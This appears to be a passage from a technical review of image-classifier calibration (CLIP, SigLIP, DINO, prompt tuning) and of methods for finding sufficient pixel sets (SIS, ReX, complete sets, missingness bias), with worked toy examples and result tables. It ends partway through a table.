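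The evidence on how pretraining data affects calibration is weaker than it seems. The 2021 comparison includes a ResNet family pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. One of the smaller models in the family had almost the same ECE with each collection (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). But the researchers calculated these figures after correcting the model's average confidence, which removes the overall overconfidence or underconfidence that pretraining data might cause.

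### Four biomedical datasets

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of their architectures, ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT, on medical images. Starting from networks trained on ImageNet, they replaced the last layer, trained that layer alone and then continued with the whole network. The datasets were:

- 780 ultrasound images of the breast, benign or malignant
- 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions, of seven types
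- 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina, in four classes
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia

On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, the old ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. The ImageNet finding that newer networks are worse calibrated therefore did not carry over. Hekler and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that convolutional networks suit standardised medical images because they are built to detect edges, textures and other local patterns. The breast dataset is too small to rank four networks with much certainty, since only part of its 780 images was available for testing.

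They then applied 15 kinds of artificial damage to the skin images. Calibration error rose along with classification error in all four architectures, including the two that had seemed to resist damage on ImageNet. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE, and BEiT's rose least.

The apparent robustness disappeared when networks with the same architectures, starting from ImageNet-trained parameters, were trained further on different images. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from how the networks were trained, particularly from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. Their experiment can't separate the effect of this pretraining from that of the methods used in the last stage of training, because both changed in relation to the test images.

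### Zero-shot CLIP

The 2021 comparison described CLIP as well calibrated for its accuracy, but *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reported that CLIP is generally miscalibrated as released. Both can be true because they concern different checkpoints. The 2021 figures are for the models that Radford and colleagues released, while the 2023 paper shows results for an open version trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. Vishniakov and colleagues found that base-sized models trained on the same collection were overconfident, with ECEs of 0.073 and 0.085.

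Their larger CLIP models did far better on ImageNet, but they were also trained on LAION-2B, which is about five times as big, so the comparison doesn't show whether model size or data helped. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) suggests that the data helped. Models trained on a subset of only 80 million pairs were significantly worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers, and even models of similar accuracy could differ in calibration. Fine-tuning CLIP raised both its accuracy and its calibration error on every test set.

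In recent measurements, the original CLIP's calibration error is moderate on average but varies between datasets. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a base-sized ViT version on 11 datasets, each with its classes split into two groups. The mean ECE was 0.036 for one group and 0.044 for the other. It was 0.015 and 0.021 on ImageNet, but 0.084 and 0.091 on satellite images of land use.

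*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports a mean zero-shot expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071 over four test sets, but three of them have an ECE of about 0.03 or less. On the fourth, accuracy is 21.9% and the ECE is 0.212, so if all of that error is overconfidence, mean confidence is about twice the accuracy.

### What prompt tuning does to familiar and new classes

Users can adapt CLIP to a task without changing the network. In prompt tuning, training replaces the hand-written words "A photo of a" with lists of numbers and adjusts them on a few labelled pictures. Much of the method's appeal is that users can then add the names of classes that had no training pictures.

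Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned CLIP with 16 pictures for each class in one group, the familiar classes, and tested it on both groups. Averaged over the 11 datasets, three tuning methods compared with untuned CLIP as follows:

| Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.5% | 0.036 | 74.3% | 0.044 |
| CoOp | 81.0% | 0.064 | 68.3% | 0.125 |
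| MaPLe | 82.4% | 0.032 | 75.2% | 0.058 |
| KgCoOp | 81.2% | 0.060 | 73.7% | 0.037 |

Sharifdeen and colleagues found that tuning tends to leave CLIP underconfident on familiar classes and overconfident on new ones. They trace this to the margin between the highest and second-highest scores, which tuning narrows for familiar classes and widens for new ones. CLIP multiplies its scores by a large factor, so a small change in the margin changes its confidence a lot. If tuning widens the margin without making the answer more reliable, CLIP becomes overconfident.

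The evidence that CoOp worsens calibration is stronger for new classes than for familiar ones. CoOp raised the ECE on new classes in 10 of the 11 datasets. It raised the ECE on familiar classes in only seven, and the aircraft dataset alone contributes more than a third of the average in the table. Aircraft types are also the worst case among the new classes, with an accuracy of 24.8% and an ECE of 0.304 for CoOp, compared with 35.9% and 0.066 for untuned CLIP. Testing the tuned classifier only on familiar classes would not reveal this problem with new ones.

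The effect of prompt tuning on calibration depends a good deal on the method. KgCoOp, for example, slightly improved calibration on new classes with little loss of accuracy. Results from other studies that report only one prompt-tuning method should therefore not be generalized to all methods.

Some methods adapt CLIP to incoming images during use, without any labels. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested several of them on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Untuned CLIP had a mean accuracy of 57.2% and an ECE of 0.050. One method, TPS, raised accuracy to 63.2% but also raised the ECE to 0.285, which made its confidence scores nearly useless as probabilities.

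### SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3

SigLIP's calibration depends on how the user turns its scores into probabilities. The sigmoid scores don't add up to 100% across the labels, and treating them as if they did can cause large errors. For example, *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) uses a procedure that lists the most probable labels until their probabilities reach a chosen total. The lists contained about 568 ImageNet classes with SigLIP's sigmoid scores, but about five after a softmax. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes probabilities computed directly from CLIP's and SigLIP's similarities, without the multiplying factor, as nearly uniform and therefore underconfident.

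SigLIP can be well calibrated when used with a softmax and a suitable scaling factor. In *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024), the base-sized SigLIP has a mean zero-shot ECE of 0.038 over six datasets, ranging from 0.009 to 0.127. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of everyday postures, found SigLIP worse calibrated than two CLIP models. But the study used the same factor for all of them, and a factor that suits CLIP may not suit SigLIP, which has a different training objective.

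DINOv2 and DINOv3 are pretrained on images without labels or text, so they have no confidence to measure until someone adds a final layer that assigns labels. According to *CanViT* (2026), only the largest version of DINOv3, which has seven billion parameters, came with such a layer for ImageNet. The confidence of the smaller versions depends on the layer each user trains, so two users of the same model could get quite different calibration.

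The available results also cover corrected confidence more fully than uncorrected confidence. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) reports its standard DINOv3 classifier only after recalibration. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), recalibration lowered the ECE of all nine classifiers of eye images, which were built on DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. But in *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026), recalibration made a DINOv2 classifier of pet breeds slightly worse. These results give no reason to assume, before testing, that a DINO-based classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

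### What a user may assume about an untested model

A classifier's architecture, size and ImageNet accuracy are poor guides to how well calibrated it is, or to whether it is overconfident or underconfident. A base-sized ConvNeXt may have an ECE of 0.025 or 0.094, and a base-sized CLIP may be well calibrated or clearly overconfident depending on who trained it. A published figure is informative if it was measured on the exact checkpoint, with the same image preprocessing, label list and conversion from scores to probabilities, and the model has not been trained further since.

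Confidence will probably fall more slowly than accuracy as images get worse, because this tendency appears in both large comparisons. If so, an overconfident classifier will probably become more overconfident. An underconfident classifier can tolerate some degradation before it becomes overconfident, but its performance on good images can't be used to predict how much. For classes added after prompt tuning, it is safer to assume that the classifier is overconfident until someone has tested it on them.

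For a first check, 400 labelled images from the place of use are enough to estimate the signed gap between confidence and accuracy to within roughly 3 points. That is precise enough to tell a classifier that is 9 points underconfident from one that is 4 points overconfident, but too coarse to approve a 99% confidence threshold.

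## Finding how few pixels keep the prediction

A well-calibrated classifier may still base its predictions on the wrong part of an image. To find out how much of the image it needs, researchers look for a small sufficient pixel set, one that gives the same prediction when every other pixel is set to a fixed baseline value.

Testing every possible set of pixels is infeasible, because an image of nine pixels already has 512 subsets and the number doubles with each additional pixel. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) proves that even confirming that a set contains no unnecessary pixels is intractable in general. Practical searches therefore take shortcuts and may miss a smaller set, so the size of the set they find is only an upper limit on the minimum.

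### Masking one pixel at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced a search for what they call sufficient input subsets. The user chooses a threshold, such as 90%, and the search looks for a few pixels that on their own give the chosen label at least that probability. It has two stages:

1. Mask the pixel whose loss lowers the label's probability least. Do the same among the remaining pixels, and continue until none is left.
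2. Starting from the fully masked image, restore the pixels in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked. Stop as soon as the probability reaches the threshold.

In this invented example, an image has nine pixels, named a to i, and a classifier has two labels, "fox" and "hyena". Each visible pixel adds the number shown here to the score for "fox", and a masked pixel adds nothing. The score for "hyena" is always 2.5.

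| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | a: 0 | b: 1 | c: 0 |
| Centre | d: 0 | e: 3 | f: 2 |
| Bottom | g: −1 | h: 1 | i: 0 |

The whole image scores 6 for "fox", and the softmax turns the lead of 3.5 into a confidence of 97.1%. The first stage then runs as follows:

| Masked at this step | Pixels left | Score for "fox" | Probability of "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | all nine | 6 | 97.1% |
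| g | eight | 7 | 98.9% |
| a, c, d, i (one by one) | b, e, f, h | 7 | 98.9% |
| b | e, f, h | 6 | 97.1% |
| h | e, f | 5 | 92.4% |
| f | e | 3 | 62.2% |
| e | none | 0 | 7.6% |

In the second stage, restoring e gives 62.2%, and then restoring f as well gives 92.4%, which passes the 90% threshold. The sufficient pixel set is e and f, or 22% of the image. With a threshold of 95%, the search would need a third pixel.

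The first stage doesn't stop when the probability first drops below the threshold, because in a real network the probability can recover as more pixels are removed. For example, it might fall below the threshold to 88% with 200 pixels left, then rise above it to 91% with 150. A search that stopped at the first drop would report more than 200 pixels, but one that starts with no pixels and adds them finds the smaller set.

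An image can contain several sufficient sets, so the full procedure masks each set it finds and searches the remaining pixels until they no longer reach the threshold. In the toy image, the other seven pixels can score at most 2 for "fox", so the search ends with one set.

### A faster version for large images

The toy search needs 45 runs of the classifier: nine to choose the first pixel, eight for the second and so on. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about four billion. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, therefore devised a batched version that uses the gradient. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, that show how fast the label's probability would change if that pixel faded slightly towards the baseline. One calculation gives all the slopes. The search masks the 100 pixels whose loss appears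 to reduce the probability least, recalculates the slopes and repeats, which takes about 900 rounds.

The second stage works as before, so the final set always reaches the threshold. But the set may be larger than the one the original search would find, because a slope predicts the effect of fading a pixel slightly, not of removing it, and because 100 pixels may matter together even if none matters alone. The batched version also needs access to the network's internal calculations, whereas the original needs only its output.

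### Testing regions and ranking pixels

Kelly and colleagues used a different tool, ReX, which also needs only the classifier's output. Chockler and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangular regions.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible and masked regions. There are 15 combinations with at least one region visible, and one of these is the whole image.
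3. Give each region a score, called its responsibility, according to how many other regions it needs to keep the label.
4. Cut the regions with high responsibility into four again and repeat, until they contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Start again from a new random cut, 20 times by default, and average each pixel's responsibility.
6. Rank the pixels by responsibility and add them to a fully masked image in that order. Stop when the original label comes first again.

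A region's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of regions in the smallest sufficient combination that includes it, counting only combinations in which every region is needed. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives an example in which a label requires five regions together, so each has a responsibility of 1/5. A region that is sufficient alone has a responsibility of 1, and one that never contributes has 0. When the label requires two regions together, ReX keeps one visible while it cuts up the other, then swaps them.

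Suppose the first random cut divides the toy image into a, bc, dg and efhi. Region efhi scores 6 for "fox", which beats the 2.5 for "hyena". The other three regions can't reach 2.5 even together, so efhi gets a responsibility of 1 and the rest get 0. ReX then cuts efhi into single pixels. Pixel e scores 3 and is sufficient alone, so its responsibility is 1. Pixels f and h score 2 and 1 and are sufficient only together, so each gets 1/2. Pixel i gets 0.

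A second cut might produce abde, cf, gh and i. Only abde is sufficient, and within it only e matters, so e gets a responsibility of 1 and every other pixel gets 0. Averaged over the two cuts, e has 1, f and h have 1/4 each, and the rest have 0. ReX adds e to the masked image first. The classifier predicts "fox" with a confidence of 62.2%, so the search stops at one pixel, or 11% of the image.

The result can depend on where the random cuts fall, so ReX averages over many of them. For instance, if the decisive part lies where the four regions meet, each region may hold an equal share of it. ReX then can't rank the regions and starts again with a new cut.

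### A confidence threshold or only the label

The first search found two pixels in the toy image and ReX found one, because the first search requires the label to reach a set probability, while ReX only requires it to rank first, however low its probability. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that a ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with 60% confidence. Given only the sufficient set of pixels that ReX found, the network still predicted "washbasin", but with 4% confidence. It took 82% of the image to match the original 60% with a set that was also necessary, meaning that masking only that set changed the prediction.

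A sufficient set of pixels also doesn't guarantee the same prediction once other pixels are restored. Kelly and Chockler found a photograph that was classified as "ladybug" both as a whole and from a handful of its pixels, but adding 10 to 20 more pixels to that handful changed the prediction to a young newt. They therefore also look for sets that are both sufficient and necessary. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX to find both kinds of set in medical images and reports that the sets meeting both conditions are generally larger.

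The two stopping rules also respond differently to a change in calibration. Halving every score in the toy example would lower the confidence on the whole image to 85.2%. A study with a 90% threshold would then exclude the image, but ReX would still return e, since halving the scores doesn't change which label ranks first. A set size from ReX therefore can't show whether the classifier is overconfident.

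Carter and colleagues measured this effect on networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. They divided each network's scores by one fitted number to correct its confidence. For VGG16, the number of test images with at least 99% confidence fell from 9,048 to 23, and the mean set size for qualifying images rose from 2.2% to 8.3%. The increase was much smaller for two ResNets, from 2.4% to 2.9% and from 2.5% to 3.5%. Set sizes at a fixed threshold are therefore hard to compare between classifiers with different calibration.

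In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) avoid running a new search for every image. They start with any method that gives each pixel an importance score. For each image in a calibration collection, they find the highest cut-off at which the pixels above it are enough to keep the label. They then choose a single cut-off that works for, say, 90% of those images. On a new image from the same source, the pixels above this cut-off keep the label with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee does not cover whether the label is correct. If the importance scores are poor, the pixels kept may include most of the image.

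### Small networks and small pictures

Carter and colleagues ran the original search on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as aeroplane, ship and bird. They tested three convolutional networks, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. With a threshold of 99%, the average sufficient set was 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or about 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels. These averages cover only the pictures that the network classified with at least 99% confidence when shown the whole picture, between 7,829 and 9,048 of the 10,000 test pictures.

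In a second experiment they kept exactly 5% of each picture's pixels, the ones the search had masked last. The networks were almost as accurate on these pixels alone as on whole pictures. ResNet18, for example, was right on 94.8% of the reduced pictures and 95.2% of the whole ones. With a random 5% of the pixels, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

Mean confidence in the original label was also 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher, depending on the network, on images reduced to 5% of their pixels than on the whole images. Carter and colleagues see this as a sign of severe "overinterpretation", their term for finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. But the search itself would tend to raise confidence, because it first masks pixels that lower the label's probability, like g in the toy image, and keeps those that support it. The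 number of pixels needed is therefore stronger evidence of overinterpretation than the rise in confidence.

Carter and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the remaining pixels by showing four volunteers 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People score about 94% on whole pictures. Four volunteers is a small sample, but the gap between 19.2% and the networks' accuracy of over 90% is too large for that to explain. The comparison favours the networks in one way, because the search chose each set of pixels to suit a network, not a person.

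The 5% remnants did not transfer well between networks. When Carter and colleagues gave the remnants from one ResNet18 to another, trained in the same way from a different random start, the second network's accuracy was only 25.8%. ResNet20 and VGG16 did little better. Networks that agree on whole pictures may therefore depend on different pixels. Averaging the outputs of several networks, or randomly deleting pixels in training and use, increased the number of pixels needed to keep the prediction.

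### Inception v3 on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues ran the batched search on Inception v3 with a threshold of 90%. The average sufficient set was 9.1% of the photograph, or about 8,200 pixels. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". In one photograph of a pizza, the set followed the plate and the table behind it. In photographs of traffic lights and street signs, it included pixels of sky.

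Over a sample of 1,000 photographs, the sets were concentrated along the borders of the images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But their own checks on CIFAR-10 show that the location of a set partly depends on the search. The batched search produced sets near the edges, which the original search had not, and ResNet20's sets moved from the bottom border towards the centre when the search broke ties between pixels at random. All these sets were sufficient, so each shows something the network can use. On ImageNet, however, they ran only the batched search, so the concentration along the borders may come partly from the search.

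A sufficient set might reflect a quirk of one network or a real pattern in the photographs. To find out which, Carter and colleagues kept only the 10% of pixels that the search ranked highest in each photograph and trained new networks on them from scratch. The new Inception v3 networks correctly classified 71.4% of test photographs reduced in the same way, compared with 77.2% for the original network on whole photographs. They argue that the small sets contain real statistical signals, which makes them possible shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label but aren't what the label describes.

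Their control experiment weakens the argument. Networks trained and tested on a random 10% of the pixels were right on 64.5% of the photographs, so the search added only about 7 percentage points. A random tenth still leaves almost 9,000 scattered pixels, which may be enough to convey rough colours and shapes. For ResNet50 the search added 10 points, raising accuracy from 55.7% to 65.7%. Unlike random pixels, the selected ones may also reveal a trained network's answer through their arrangement, because the search used that network to find pixels that supported its answer.

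The evidence from CIFAR-10 is stronger, because random pixels were much less useful there. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels classified only 50% to 54% of pictures correctly, compared with 92% to 95% for networks trained on selected pixels. Yet the networks trained on selected pixels classified only 21% to 42% of whole pictures correctly. Carter and colleagues explain that whole pictures were too different from anything these networks had seen in training.

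### Fifteen large classifiers

Carter and colleagues mostly tested older convolutional networks and published only one example from a vision transformer. Kelly and colleagues covered larger and newer models. They ran ReX with a baseline value of zero on 15 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 500 of them labelled. The sizes given here are averages over the labelled photographs, and the other 500 gave similar averages.

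| Family (three classifiers each) | Mean set size | Mean size, right answers | Mean size, wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% | 80.0–84.0% |

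The differences between families are too large to be chance, and they also appeared in a smaller check on 50 photographs from another collection, Caltech-256. Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger models pretrained on more images tend to need less of the picture, and suggest that the very small sets may indicate overfitting. But overfitting usually lowers accuracy on new images, as Carter and colleagues point out, and ConvNeXt and EVA were clearly more accurate than ResNet and Inception.

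The number of pixels a classifier needs is also only loosely related to its accuracy. ViT Large was the most accurate, at 90.0%, and its average set covered 9.9% of the image. The billion-parameter EVA was 89.4% accurate, and its average set covered 5.4%. ViT Large needed almost twice as many pixels, although it classified only three more of the 500 photographs correctly.

Size doesn't explain the differences either. Within the ViT family, the two "Huge" classifiers needed 10.3% and 15.6% of pixels, both more than the smaller ViT Large. The 15 classifiers also differ in pretraining data, pretraining method and the resolution of the images they accept, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of these. EVA, for instance, is large, but it was also pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures, which may have made it unusually good at classifying masked images.

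Different classifiers also had different sufficient sets. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no shared pixels. Between the most accurate classifiers of the five families, the average coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

These low values don't mean that the classifiers use unrelated parts of the image. EVA and ConvNeXt had a coefficient of 0.29, while two randomly placed sets of their average sizes would have one of about 0.06. The lowest value, 0.14, is for EVA and Inception. Inception's sets are about four times as large as EVA's, so the coefficient could reach only about 0.38 even if every EVA pixel lay inside Inception's set.

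ReX also reports only the set of pixels it ranks highest, though an image may have several such sets. Chockler and colleagues found four separate sets in one photograph of a starfish. Two classifiers might be able to use all the same sets, but if ReX ranked a different one first for each classifier, the measured overlap would be zero.

### Why Inception v3 has two figures

Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the image in Carter and colleagues' study and 23.9% in Kelly and colleagues'. Given the stopping rules, we would expect the opposite. A set of pixels that gives a label 90% probability also puts that label first, so on the same image the smallest set that keeps the label can't be larger than the smallest set that reaches 90%. If both searches had found the smallest sets for the same network and photographs, Kelly and colleagues' figure would have been 9.1% or less.

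Part of the difference may come from the choice of photographs. Carter and colleagues used only those that the network classified with at least 90% confidence, which were fewer than half of ImageNet's validation photographs. Kelly and colleagues also included photographs that the network classified with less confidence. The studies also took their versions of Inception v3 from different software libraries. The baseline is a less likely cause, since both studies set masked pixels to zero after normalising the image.

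The search can make a large difference by itself. Chockler and colleagues ranked the pixels of ImageNet photographs with ReX and several other methods, then used the same final step for all of them, adding pixels in order until the original label returned. Grad-CAM ranks pixels by using the network's internal gradients. LIME fits a simple model to the network's answers on partly masked copies of the image, RISE averages over random masks, and KernelSHAP estimates how much each part contributes to the score. The average share of the image needed was:

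| Ranking method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 2.9% | 3.3% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 3.4% | 4.9% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 4.9% | 6.5% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 6.2% | 10.3% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 43.6% | 66.9% | 54.8% |

For the same ResNet50, the figure ranges from 3.3% to 66.9%. The larger figures come from poor rankings that put many unhelpful pixels ahead of useful ones. ReX gave the smallest sets for all three networks, but the comparison did not include Carter and colleagues' batched search. The two Inception v3 results suggest that the batched search may find smaller sets than ReX, at least for that network. Kelly and colleagues' 23.9% is therefore better read as the share of pixels ReX needed to recover the label than as the minimum that keeps Inception v3's prediction.

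The order of the three networks varies less across methods than the set sizes do. Four of the five methods found the smallest sets for ConvNeXt, followed by ResNet50 and then ViT. But this order doesn't hold for every checkpoint in these families. In Kelly and colleagues' study, ViT Large needed less of the image than any of the ResNets. Their 152-layer ResNets needed 13.4% to 14.4% of the image, about four times as much as the 50-layer ResNet here, although both studies used ReX. A set size is informative only alongside the exact checkpoint, the search method and its settings, and the choice of images.

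### Whether wrong answers need fewer pixels

The two studies also had opposite results for wrong answers. Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets for wrong answers than for right ones, at every threshold they tried, on both ordinary and artificially damaged CIFAR-10 pictures. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for wrong answers in all 15 classifiers. After allowing for differences between the classifiers, they estimated the increase at 2.6% of the image, and at 3.3% on Caltech-256.

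The stopping rules may explain this, because they lead the studies to examine different mistakes. Carter and colleagues used a 99% threshold, so their search covers only mistakes that the network made with at least 99% confidence. Something in those images strongly favours the wrong label, and it may be small. Kelly and colleagues included every mistake, whatever the network's confidence. In many mistakes, two labels have similar scores, and keeping the wrong label ahead then takes more pixels.

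If the score for "hyena" in the toy image is always 5.5 instead of 2.5, the classifier still predicts "fox" on the whole image, with a score of 6 and 62.2% confidence. But pixel e is no longer enough to keep that prediction, and neither are e and f together. The smallest set that keeps "fox" now has three pixels, such as e, f and h. ReX would count this image as having a large set, whereas a study with a 90% confidence threshold would leave it out.

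Carter and colleagues found smaller pixel sets for wrong answers than for right ones, and low confidence alone can't explain the difference. Even among the pictures that passed their confidence threshold, the wrong answers had lower average confidence. The researchers point out that this should have made the sets for wrong answers larger, since the network's confidence was already closer to the threshold. The smaller sets therefore support the idea that confident mistakes come from small misleading features.

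This explanation remains untested, because the studies also differ in their networks and pictures, and neither applied both stopping rules to the same mistakes. It matters for Kelly and colleagues' proposal to use set size to check individual answers, because the warning sign would be an unusually large set under their rule but an unusually small one under Carter and colleagues' rule.

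## Checking whether a small pixel set shows reliance or an effect of masking

A sufficient pixel set shows that a classifier can reach its answer from those pixels when a fixed value covers the rest of the image. To conclude that the classifier relies on those pixels alone when the whole image is visible, one must also know that no other part of the image would have worked as well and that the masking itself did not help to produce the answer. Kelly and colleagues come close to drawing this conclusion when they write that large models "tend to utilize very little of the available input".

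### Enough is not the same as needed

In the nine-pixel toy image, pixel e alone is enough for the classifier to answer "fox", with a score of 3 against 2.5 for "hyena". But e isn't necessary, because when only e is masked, the other eight pixels also score 3 and the answer is still "fox".

Kelly and Chockler separate these cases with two further definitions. A set is necessary if masking it while leaving the rest of the image unmasked changes the label. A set is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller part of it is both.

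They also add a condition on confidence. A set is δ-confident when the classifier's confidence on it is at least δ × c, where c is its confidence on the whole image. In the toy image, c is 97.1%, so pixel e, with a confidence of 62.2%, passes at δ = 0.6 but fails at δ = 0.7.

| Pixels | Shown alone | Rest of the image without them | Kind of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | fox, 62.2% | fox, 62.2% | sufficient only |
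| e, f | fox, 92.4% | hyena, 81.8% | complete |
| b, e, f | fox, 97.1% | hyena, 92.4% | matches the original confidence |

Kelly and Chockler call pixel b in the last row an adjustment pixel. It isn't needed for the label and only brings the confidence to its original level. Adjustment pixels can also lower confidence. In their washbasin photograph, the complete set had a confidence of 75.7%, well above the 60% for the whole picture, and further pixels brought it back down. With the complete set masked, the network labeled the picture "toilet seat".

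Kelly and Chockler ranked pixels with ReX and measured how much of the image was needed, averaged over a ResNet50, a MobileNet and a Swin Transformer. Keeping the label took about 4% of the image, while matching the original confidence with a complete set took about 53%. Ranking the pixels with LIME instead raised the first figure to 14% but barely changed the second, which was 54%.

The 53% doesn't measure reliance either, because the search matches the original confidence to four decimal places by default and so may add many pixels that barely affect the answer. Kelly and Chockler did not test ConvNeXt or EVA, the families with the smallest sufficient sets in the 2025 comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the image those networks need for a complete set.

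An image with several separate sufficient sets makes the gap wider. Suppose that revealing more of an image never takes the label away once the classifier has reached it. Kelly and Chockler prove that a necessary set must then overlap every sufficient one. If a photograph of a peacock has four separate sufficient sets, masking one leaves three others intact, and only a mask that damages all four can change the answer. A classifier with many alternative routes to the label would have small sufficient sets and large necessary ones. That is close to the opposite of short-sightedness. (Real classifiers sometimes do lose the label when more pixels appear, so the theorem is only a guide.)

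Kelly and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, saying explicitly that a sufficient set need not be the only information relevant to the classifier. This is a good defence of their measurements, but it doesn't support their description of the classifiers as "myopic". That is a claim about information the classifiers don't use, which a test of sufficiency doesn't measure.

Whether a set is necessary also depends on the list of labels. Kelly and Chockler show an image of a colobus monkey whose complete set includes the muzzle. With that set masked, ResNet50 classified the image as "guenon", another monkey. The remaining pixels were therefore enough to identify a monkey but not the species, so someone who needs only the broader category would not consider the muzzle necessary.

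### What the masking adds to the picture

Masking pixels can systematically change a classifier's predictions for reasons other than the loss of information, an effect that *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) named missingness bias. A photograph with 95% of its pixels set to one value is unlike ordinary training data, and the classifier processes the fill as part of the image. Convolutional networks are susceptible because they need a complete grid of pixels, so the masked positions must be filled with something.

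The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example from that work. After researchers masked random square regions of a flatworm photograph, a network labelled it "crossword puzzle", which fits the pattern of the mask but has nothing to do with the worm. A small vision transformer either kept its original answer or gave one that fit what was still visible.

Masking can also distort a transformer's predictions. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a ViT to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumor", both when shown the whole scan and when shown only some of the relevant parts. When they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible, the label changed to "healthy". Masking skewed predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when they avoided masking the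 central patches where a tumour was most likely to be.

This kind of skew distorts the size of sufficient sets. As Kelly and Chockler point out, the smallest sufficient set for a label is empty if a fully masked image already gets that label. A classifier that labels a blank scan "healthy" needs no visible pixels to keep that answer, but it needs enough of them to change the answer to "tumour". A user could easily misread this difference as a sign that healthy scans are simple and tumours complicated. The wide spread of set sizes that Carter and colleagues found between ImageNet classes may partly reflect which labels the baseline value makes more likely.

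### Separating information from the effects of the mask

Decker and colleagues worked out how these distortions enter a common measure of importance. They fix a set of pixel positions and compare the classifier's log loss on fully masked images with its log loss when only those positions are visible. The improvement is the set's predictive power, and it splits exactly into three parts:

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

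Baseline bias is how far the classifier's probabilities for a fully masked image are from the actual label frequencies. Information is the mutual information between prediction and label. Calibration error is how far the classifier's probabilities when only the set is visible are from the actual label frequencies among images that receive those probabilities. Baseline bias and calibration error are both Kullback–Leibler divergences, which average ln(true probability / stated probability), weighted by the true probabilities.

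Suppose half of all scans show a tumour, and the classifier gives a blank scan 90% for "healthy". The baseline bias is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51

Now suppose someone restores a few pixels that carry no information about tumours but make the scan look more normal, and the classifier returns to 50% for each label. Information and calibration error are both zero for these pixels, yet their predictive power is 0.51. Conversely, calibration error with the pixels restored can make informative pixels look uninformative, because the classifier assigns bad probabilities when it sees them. Predictive power equals information only if the classifier is calibrated under all the maskings involved, including the blank image.

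The result concerns fixed positions averaged over a dataset, whereas ReX searches for a different set of pixels in each image. For single images, Decker and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far miscalibration can shift the importance scores of methods such as KernelSHAP. The limit is too loose to be of much use, because holding with 95% probability requires it to allow a mean squared shift of at least 4.9. The scores KernelSHAP estimates for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can't exceed 4.

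Their measurements are more informative. They masked ImageNet photographs to different degrees and calculated the calibration error at each level on at least 5,000 images not used to fit the corrections. The table gives the error at the masking level where it was highest.

| Classifier | Zero baseline, uncorrected | Zero, ordinary temperature scaling | Zero, ReCalX | Blur, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
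| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 | 0.416 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
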